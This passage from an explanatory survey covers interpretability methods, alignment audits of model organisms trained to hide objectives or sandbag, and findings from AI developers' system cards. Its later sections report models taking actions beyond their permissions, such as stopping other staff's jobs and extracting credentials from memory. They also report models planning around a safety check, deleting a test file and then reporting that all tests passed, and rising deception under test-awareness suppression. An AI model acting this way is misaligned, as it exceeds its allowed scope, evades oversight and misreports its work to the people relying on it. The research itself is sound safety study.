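A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines whether the remaining nonzero weights can be interpreted outside a chosen task, since one weight can take part in many circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of them can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. Because the zeros alone would make a model that keeps one weight in a thousand 99.9% interpretable, the share of nonzero weights that can be explained is the more informative figure.

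### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model takes a month to train, a comparable sparse one would take about 8 to 83 years on the same hardware.

Better engineering could remove some of this inefficiency, but some of it comes from the design of AI chips. These chips are fast because they have specialised circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When the nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use its slower general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100, the general-purpose circuits perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the specialised ones. The researchers argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match the speed of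 one designed for blocks, because it would need extra space for wiring.

Size is the other limit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its ability and its readability. However, the researchers have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way, or use the method to explain one completely. In a summary of the paper, they call the work "a very ambitious bet".

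### Models built around named concepts

Concept-based models instead leave most of the network alone and make the last step readable. In the original design, from 2020, a network first converts its input into scores for a list of named concepts, then decides using only those scores. The bank's loan system from earlier might score each applicant on "steady income" and "existing debt" and add up the scores with fixed weights. A regulator could then see which concept led to an applicant's rejection.

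Language is harder because nobody can list every concept a sentence might involve. The large-scale example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026 and described at length that June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. An automated system had labelled the training text, about 11 billion short passages, with some 33,000 named concepts. The model also learned about 101,000 "discovered" concepts without labels.

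The concepts come in between the network's last layer and the table that scores each possible word. A concept module splits the final activation into three parts:

activation = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the named and discovered concepts leave out. Because the scoring step only multiplies and adds, each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If the named concepts contribute 2, the discovered concepts 5 and the residual −1, the score is 6. For a question about putting all of one's savings into a single stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

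Guide Labs reports that Steerling averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. This is higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%), but lower than Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and much lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%), all of which were trained with more computing power. The lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from one test of school mathematics, a subject whose share of the training data Guide Labs increased in the last stage. On the other six tests, Llama 2 averages 54.0% and Steerling 52.9%.

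Comparisons like this mix the effect of the concepts with the effect of the data. A cleaner test is to train the same network with and without the concept module, which the company did with smaller models. The module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about frontier models, because the largest of those runs took about a 250th of the computing power used for Steerling-8B.

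The named concepts give people limited control over the model. Adebayo says that suppressing the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. But after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts in a steering test never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. Guide Labs then added four short phases of practice to the last stage of training to teach the model to respond to steering.

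All of these results come from Guide Labs itself. The company has published the model's weights, so outsiders can check the finished model. But it did not release the training code, which makes the comparisons with and without particular components much harder to repeat.

### What could be in the residual?

Because of the residual, the concept module's three parts always add up to exactly the activation that the module started with, so in ordinary use it blocks nothing. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* incorrectly describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The model relies on concepts only because of how the company trained it. For example, training randomly dropped some of the residual so that the model could not depend on it too heavily.

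By the company's measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions, counting both the named and the discovered ones. The measure ignores minus signs, so in the example above, where the contributions were 2, 5 and −1, it gives 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. The named concepts supplied only 2 of those 8, or a quarter.

A small residual can also decide the outcome. Suppose that the model is choosing between two answers:

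| Answer | From concepts | From the residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| No | 6.6 | +0.9 | 7.5 |

Concepts account for 93% of the first answer and 88% of the second. They favour "yes", but the residual makes the model output "no". In Gurnee and colleagues' work on the J-space, a small part of the activation mattered a great deal, so the possibility that a small residual decides the answer is worth taking seriously.

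The obvious remedy is to remove the residual. Guide Labs, a company founded to build readable models, tried this in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, the model scored about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. The model was also clearly worse at predicting text without it, so the company kept the residual and gave up some readability for performance.

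Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is reassuring about ordinary questions, but much less so about a motive that rarely affects the model's answers. If the residual changed one answer in 10,000, the benchmark score would move by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The design does make it easy to check whether something outside the concepts contributed to a behavior. If the coding agent that deleted the failing test had been built this way, investigators could replay the episode with the residual switched off. If the agent no longer deleted the test, they would know the residual had contributed. If it still did, they could look at which concepts were responsible.

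They might not learn much from the names, though. The concepts in Guide Labs' library mostly describe a text's topic and features such as tone. "Software testing" could be active whatever the agent's reason for deleting the test. A named concept can also contain information that its name doesn't indicate, a problem known as concept leakage. In the company's example, the concept "sports" also contains information about gender. The numbers would correctly show how much "sports" contributed, but a reader would still misunderstand why.

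A pseudonymous forum post about *Steerling-8B* goes further, warning that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the final step, where changing a concept's contribution changes the scores. But the concept module comes after all 32 of the network's layers, which are as opaque as those in any other model. These layers could arrive at an answer through a process the concepts don't reflect, then activate the concepts that lead to it. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

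### Where the cost could be worth paying

Weight-sparse models are so expensive that the expense alone explains why frontier developers have not adopted them. Concept-based models are far less expensive, but they remain unproven at the scale and with the training methods that frontier developers use. Steerling's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. Frontier models then go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and this might lead a model to learn to route information through the residual or hide it in a convenient concept. A developer would have to accept weaker performance now in return for transparency that might not survive the rest of training. Competition pushes developers to favor performance over transparency, as OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth in Astra shows.

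The case for building transparent networks is stronger for narrow systems that make important decisions, such as scoring loans or screening job applicants. These can be small, and experts can often list the concepts that ought to matter. The developer may then be able to leave out the residual and measure how much accuracy is lost. The main benefit to a regulator is protection against unfair or mistaken criteria, since a loan-scoring network is unlikely to have motives in the sense used here.

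Sparse models are more promising as a reference for learning about the motives of larger models. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and see whether the mechanisms they find in them recur in frontier models. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

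Bridges also leave a residual, because anything the dense model does that the sparse one fails to match stays unexplained. To limit the resources needed, the researchers suggest covering only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. They would then need genuine examples of that behaviour, which are as hard to find here as they are for linear probes.

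## Can an audit find a motive that has been hidden?

Real examples of a model hiding its objective are so scarce that researchers make their own. They train an ordinary language model to behave in a chosen way, and often to deny the behaviour. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Its makers know what they trained into it, so they can mark an investigator's answer right or wrong, which nobody can do with a commercial model.

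Researchers can use model organisms to test alignment audits, which are systematic searches for unwanted goals or dispositions in a model. In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model organism. Another team, which doesn't know what the first one did, has limited time to find out what is wrong with the model.

### Games with human auditors

Much of the later work builds on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave their model organism the objective of earning high scores from its reward model and trained it to conceal that objective. A reward model is the network that scores a model's answers during training, and because it has biases, an answer can score highly without helping the user. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective.

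So people can sometimes find a concealed objective, but it is harder to say how much interpretability helped. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which sparse-autoencoder features were active, though this was one of several techniques in the game. An auditor who can search a model's training data might find the objective there without examining any activations. To measure how much a tool helps, one has to run the same audit with and without it, and four teams are too few for that.

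The game also introduced the black-box trick of having the model write the user's next message. Training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret in another role.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute that went much worse for the auditors. They had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Two were sandbagging. The other three were not, but could have odd habits that the opposing team had added to make them look suspicious.

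Given 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. In a second phase, when they could also retrain the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

Taylor and colleagues warn that there were too few models to estimate a detection rate reliably. The opposing team was also trying hard to win, as a dishonest developer might. A motive that arose by accident could be easier to find.

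### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones.

Researchers built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the models subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. Others withhold information from users who might harm animals. Others, when given an impossible programming problem, write code that contains ready-made answers to the tests and present it as a complete solution.

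The researchers taught each of the fourteen behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training taught the models to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. With two teaching methods and two kinds of concealment training for each behaviour, the researchers made 56 models in total.

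The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and use one other tool, and then it submitted ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. Every model had something hidden to find, so the audits could not measure a false alarm rate.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
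|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. In prefilling, it supplies the first words of the model's reply. Both are black-box techniques, and neither was useful until the researchers added a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and ran them all.

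None of the white-box tools (sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering) did as well as the three techniques with a helper. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. After the stronger concealment training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

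The way the researchers trained a model affected audit success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. Audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and on those models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

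The success of text completion is also less impressive than it looks. With a helper, the technique found the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models. Those models had learned the behaviour from raw text, and the technique has them produce raw text, so it may be recovering something close to the training documents. A model that acquired a motive in some other way might be less likely to reveal it in raw text.

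These numbers are also limited as evidence about motives, because an audit succeeds if it names the behaviour, whatever the cause. If a model plants answers to tests, an audit that reports this would succeed whether the model does it out of habit or because it favours a passing grade.

### From a clue to a conclusion

In many of the failed audits, the agent had the evidence it needed. One model's hidden behaviour was planting answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for planted answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

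They suggest several reasons for it. Agents often ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available without a helper, they never used it. Other tools distracted them. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents then spent their time investigating the false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that had just the chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up themes from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to what the researchers had planted.

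It is also easier to recognise that evidence fits a known answer than to think of the answer. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery.

White-box tools could make a large difference when a clue suggested an obvious question. One of the document-trained models was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat, and in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box techniques with a helper.

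These results fit the lowest of the four grades of evidence. The tools supplied leads, which the agent had to turn into an explanation by questioning the model. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so its limited ability may explain part of the gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow as agents improve. The false leads are a harder problem, since even a more capable agent has to decide which of several hundred feature labels to take seriously.

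### When does looking inside beat asking?

AuditBench compares tools by how often they lead to the right answer. A white-box tool can therefore score well even if the auditor could have got the same answer by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate what the tool contributes from what the auditor could learn by asking. The experiment controls how honestly the models explain themselves.

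The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model from Google to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each copy sees ten facts about a case, and its rule depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers trained some copies to give the true rule as their reason and others to give a false rule based on different facts. They did not train the rest to explain their decisions.

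The auditor, again an AI system, saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict the others. Sometimes it also had the model's own explanation or the output of one white-box tool.

| What the auditor had | Honest explanations | No training in explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
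| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Decisions and sparse-autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the only white-box tools that reliably helped were relevance patching and a simpler related method, which improved the predictions by roughly three to five points. Both use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a given part of the input changed slightly.

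Zhong and colleagues examined why the other tools failed. A useful tool should give high scores to the facts that the rule depends on. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation in scores came from which fact was being scored, such as the colour of a car, and only about 2% from whether that fact mattered to the decision. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed what the input was about, which anyone could see by reading it. Information can be present in a network without being used, and an auditor looking for motives needs to know which information the network uses.

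The paper also proves an upper limit on how much a white-box tool can help the best possible auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor has already learned from the model's past decisions and explanations. It is measured in nats, a unit slightly larger than a bit. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the auditor has already learned the model's complete rule, I is zero and no tool can add anything.

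Relevance patching helped more when the auditor had less other information, raising accuracy by about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions instead of ten. The prediction scores also understate how well it identified the facts that mattered, because the auditor could pick the right facts and still get the thresholds wrong. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to build a better auditor from these tools, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

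Auditing a commercial model is harder than Pando's test because investigators don't have a list of candidate motives that is sure to include the right one. Pando's auditor had a list of ten facts and knew that the rule involved some of them.

### Are planted motives unusually easy to find?

All these tests assume that a motive planted by researchers resembles one a model might pick up in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt this.

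To make a model organism, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means giving it a little more training, on a large pile of examples about one subject. Minder and colleagues ran models on ordinary web text before and after such training. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over 10,000 texts:

trace = average of (activation after − activation before)

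Suppose training shifts the activation by (0.5, 0.1) on a text about football and by (0.3, −0.1) on one about tax. The average shift is (0.4, 0). Averaging largely cancels the part of the shift that depends on the text and leaves the part that occurs whatever the model is reading.

That shift revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers used it to steer a model, the model wrote text much like its training examples. One model had acquired a fondness for cats. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered version began to offer a cat-themed coffee.

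They then gave the traces to an auditing agent, along with five chances to question the models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 model organisms. An agent without the traces identified it for 39%, even with fifty chances. An agent that had the traces but asked no questions reached 82%.

The researchers think the models had overfitted, learning to lean towards the subject in every context because every training example was about it. Cancelling the shift made the models worse at predicting their training examples, as expected if they had overfitted. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

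Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it shouldn't leave such an obvious trace. Minder and colleagues checked models after the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and found few traces or none. This is a reason to expect tools that rely on such traces to do worse on commercial models, but it isn't a direct test, because nobody had hidden a motive in the chatbot training.

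Mixing unrelated text into the training data appears to help. When the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. However, some of the models also learned the planted material less well, which may explain part of the improvement in realism.

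### The same behaviour, taught in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tried to remove that complication. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Frequency therefore couldn't explain why a tool found the same quirk more easily in some models than in others.

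Across the seven methods, activation oracles led an auditor to the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The success rate was only 10.8% for a method that repeated part of the original model's training with the quirk worked into the data from the start, which is probably closer to how a real motive would arise. The researchers then used the finished models for distillation, training new models to imitate their answers. The new models displayed the quirks about as often as the models they imitated, but the success rate was only 16.3%.

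The researchers suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read because their training examples are written in an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model. A distilled model learns from answers that sound like a normal chatbot's. If so, some of the success in earlier tests came from detecting odd training data and would not carry over to a motive that formed without such data.

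Diluting the training data with unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The best training method for one quirk was often not the best for another, and the ranking of methods sometimes changed when the researchers started from a different model. Most tools did better when the auditor could compare the organism with the model it came from. A developer auditing its own new model can look at earlier versions, but ordinary training changes so much between versions that a hidden motive would be one difference among thousands.

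These models were very small, with about a billion weights, and the quirks were far simpler than a concealed plan. A larger model might represent a serious motive more clearly, or hide it better. Still, the experiment shows that a tool's success rate can fall by more than half even when the model displays the behaviour just as often.

### Damaged models can also make tools look worse

Model organisms may make auditing tools look better than they are, but *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that they can also make the tools look worse. Narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, which may make the model harder to interpret.

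Two models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection had learned false facts about baking cakes and stated them equally often, about 71% of the time. One could still hold a normal conversation, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens found more words related to the false facts in the model that could still converse. Across 19 models from the collection, the logit lens generally worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

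Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another instead of copying a target answer. Before retraining, the models' written reasoning was easy to tell apart from that of the model they came from, and retraining repaired much of this damage. The logit lens's results tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. Part of its poor results in *Pando* may therefore be due to damage to the models.

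To study a more realistic fault, they trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. They audited 163 of these models. White-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made it slightly worse at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, auditors' success depended heavily on whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more conversational ability. These are all correlations, so something else about the training could be responsible.

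The researchers recommend undoing some of the damage by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.5 afterwards, setting q to 0.8 makes it 1.4. In a model with the age bias, this setting left biased decisions about as frequent as before and restored much of the medical accuracy the model had lost. The biased decisions became too rare for the experiment only when q fell to 0.6 or lower. So at least some of the damage was a side effect that the planted behaviour did not depend on, and auditors can be tested on models without that side effect.

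Unrealistic training can make a tool look better or worse than it is, so a success rate on model organisms can't simply be lowered to estimate the rate on commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way is closest to how a real hidden motive would form. AuditBench's 58% is a measured rate, the third grade of evidence, for the 56 models in its collection. An auditor who uses the same technique on a model awaiting release and finds nothing can't conclude that the technique would have had a 58% chance of detecting a hidden motive.

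## What has looking inside changed in decisions to release a model?

A developer with a newly trained model has to decide whether to release it, to whom and under what restrictions, using audits of unknown reliability. The system card that the developer publishes with the model is often the fullest public account of how it decided.

Anthropic's cards are a good record of what internal evidence has contributed, because its researchers have looked inside one new model after another and reported what they found. They have used the evidence mainly to judge how far to trust their behavioural tests and to find faults in training. Anthropic did not give an internal finding as its reason for holding a model back in any of the releases below.

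### Suppressing the idea of a test

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions an example from the year before, when researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's features at different stages of training and found a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. Some of that model's good results might therefore have come from recognising the tests.

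Anthropic responded with an experiment that it has repeated on later models. The Opus 4.6 version follows the method in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5.

The researchers first find a direction for "this is a test". They give the model two nearly identical prompts, one saying that the assistant is being tested and the other that it is having a conversation. At each layer, they subtract one prompt's activations from the other's.

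They then rerun the behavioural tests while subtracting that direction from the model's activations. In the middle layer, the vector they subtract is about a tenth as long as an average activation. Subtracting much more than that makes the output degenerate. Many of the tests are automated audits, in which another Claude model stages a situation, talks to the model under test and scores its conduct.

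Subtracting a direction from a model's activations could make it behave worse, whatever that direction represents. The researchers therefore also subtract control directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations normally, 3% with a control direction subtracted and 7% with the test direction subtracted. Only the increase from 3% to 7% is evidence about the idea of a test.

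In Opus 4.6, the researchers tried suppressing four directions. Suppressing the one that contrasted testing with conversation increased misconduct, while suppressing the other three, including one that contrasted fiction with reality, had much smaller effects. Most of the increase came from the model helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives the model. In staged scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, frame somebody for a crime or sabotage research, misconduct stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

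| Model | What the researchers suppressed | What happened in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Four directions contrasting tests with ordinary use, or fiction with reality | One direction raised misconduct above Opus 4.5's normal rate, but not to Sonnet 4.5's |
| Mythos Preview (an early version) | Three directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed | Misconduct rose, but stayed below the normal rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
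| Opus 4.7 | Representations of being tested | Deception rose more than it had in earlier models |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the directions and the audit scenarios changed between models. Anthropic also describes the effects loosely, calling the same Opus 4.6 result "modest" in one place and "moderate" in another.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse. In that case, it would be suspicious of a real criminal too, and the unmodified tests would be accurate.

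The second interpretation fits Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, less well. A model might need some suspicion to notice a user's bad intentions, but it shouldn't need any to avoid deceiving that user. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rise in deception needed more work and had not fully resolved it before release. This is the clearest case of a worrying internal result that did not stop a release.

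The experiment can err in either direction. To check whether the suppression had worked on Opus 4.6, the researchers applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario. The model had almost stopped mentioning tests, but the oracle still detected signs of test awareness fairly often, so the true effect on behaviour could be larger than the measured one. But the researchers also subtract the same amount whether or not the idea of a test is present. This could push a model past neutral, towards representing everything as real, which isn't its normal state in use.

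### Mythos Preview and the 24-hour review

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to partners that maintain important software. The company's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting security holes as the main reason. Anthropic did not base the decision on anything in the model's activations, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it.

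Internal evidence did play a part in an earlier decision about the same model. For the first time, Anthropic kept a new model out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while a team looked for signs of misalignment. The suppression experiment was one of about a dozen checks. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended deploying the model internally, and Anthropic did.

Early versions then worried Anthropic by going beyond what they had been asked or allowed to do. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Others searched the memory of running programs for passwords and keys that staff had deliberately not given them. Anthropic concedes that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, partly because its tests did not reproduce long working sessions well. The suppression experiment had the same limitation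 because it reran the same kind of test.

The researchers also measured how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. They applied a verbalizer just before the model started each reply. In the audits, 7.6% of replies showed awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83% showed none. In most of the 7.6%, the model's text gave no hint of that awareness. Unspoken awareness appeared in about 29% of audit conversations. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, it appeared in 7 of about 2,700 replies.

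Anthropic judged that 29% was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. Here an internal measurement directly affected how much weight the company gave its behavioural tests.

But the awareness was particularly common in scenarios where the model faced shutdown, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation or came across wrongdoing. Those are the scenarios an auditor would most want a model to treat as real, so the average understates the problem. The coding sessions aren't a close comparison, because most coding work has much less at stake. In the model's favour, its scores on the scenarios it tended to recognise as tests were not obviously different from its scores on the rest.

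### Does the model know that it is breaking a rule?

In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has filters that block risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, is the same network without some of those filters. In the system card for both models, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

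The earlier experiments on Mythos Preview suggest that such findings may not prove bad intent. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the signing credentials. It eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the attempt, and the verbalizer's output described it as "risky", but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong.

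The researchers then steered the model with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Suppressing the feature made the model stop hunting for credentials and do the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the hunting, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. They think the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Weak activation makes the action more likely to come up and strong activation leads to refusal, so a higher reading does not always mean more danger.

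In another session, an automated safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned a way around it. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check rather than a belief that evading it was wrong. If the evidence on Mythos 5 is of the same kind, "aware" means that the network represents the action as rule-breaking or unsafe, which doesn't show that the model favours breaking rules.

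Steering Mythos Preview with directions for peaceful and relaxed emotional states made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Training a model to be calmer might therefore make it more reckless.

In one training episode, Mythos Preview behaved much like the coding agent that deleted a failing test. It had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion.

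The model never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions did at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The verbalizer could have inferred some of this from the model's instructions, which said that most of its reward came from passing the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, which Anthropic suspects is a limitation of its autoencoder. The verbalizer's descriptions are a good lead on why the model deleted the file, but the researchers did not test whether the representation of a grader affected what the model did.

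### Faults in training

Internal evidence has had more practical effect before release, while the developer can still change the model. During Mythos Preview's training, researchers periodically screened transcripts for features related to deception, cheating and other concerns. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set, had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and reviewed the most worrying ones themselves.

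In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. This was a valid solution, so a test of the result alone would have found nothing wrong. But rewarding this workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way, but it never used the features as a training signal. That is a sensible precaution, because a network penalised for having an active deception feature could learn to deceive without activating it.

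Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24, then wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model was reading the question. This was consistent with what the researchers knew about its training, which had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong.

The tools were less useful for explaining broader changes in behaviour. Mythos Preview cheated on tasks and took excessive initiative more often during the later stages of training, and the researchers struggled to connect this to particular internal representations. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehaviour.

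### Objections to Anthropic's process

Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a nearly final draft of the alignment section. According to longform.social, Mythos Preview pointed to time pressure, open questions about test awareness, and less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. Its overall verdict on Opus 4.7, quoted in natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior".

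One possible defence is that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. That is reasonable for risks that depend on ability, but much less convincing for motives, because a less capable model can have worse motives.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the separate problem that many of the evaluators belong to the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may simply reflect shared assumptions. This problem extends to internal evidence, because Claude models sort the flagged transcripts and grade the verbalizer's descriptions. The verbalizer for Mythos Preview was also trained from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

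Anthropic can reply that outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview's comments on Opus 4.7 were unflattering. Neither point shows that the graders' judgements are accurate. An easy check would be to have another company's model grade a sample of the same transcripts. The critique is that some of the verdicts on Opus 4.8 are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

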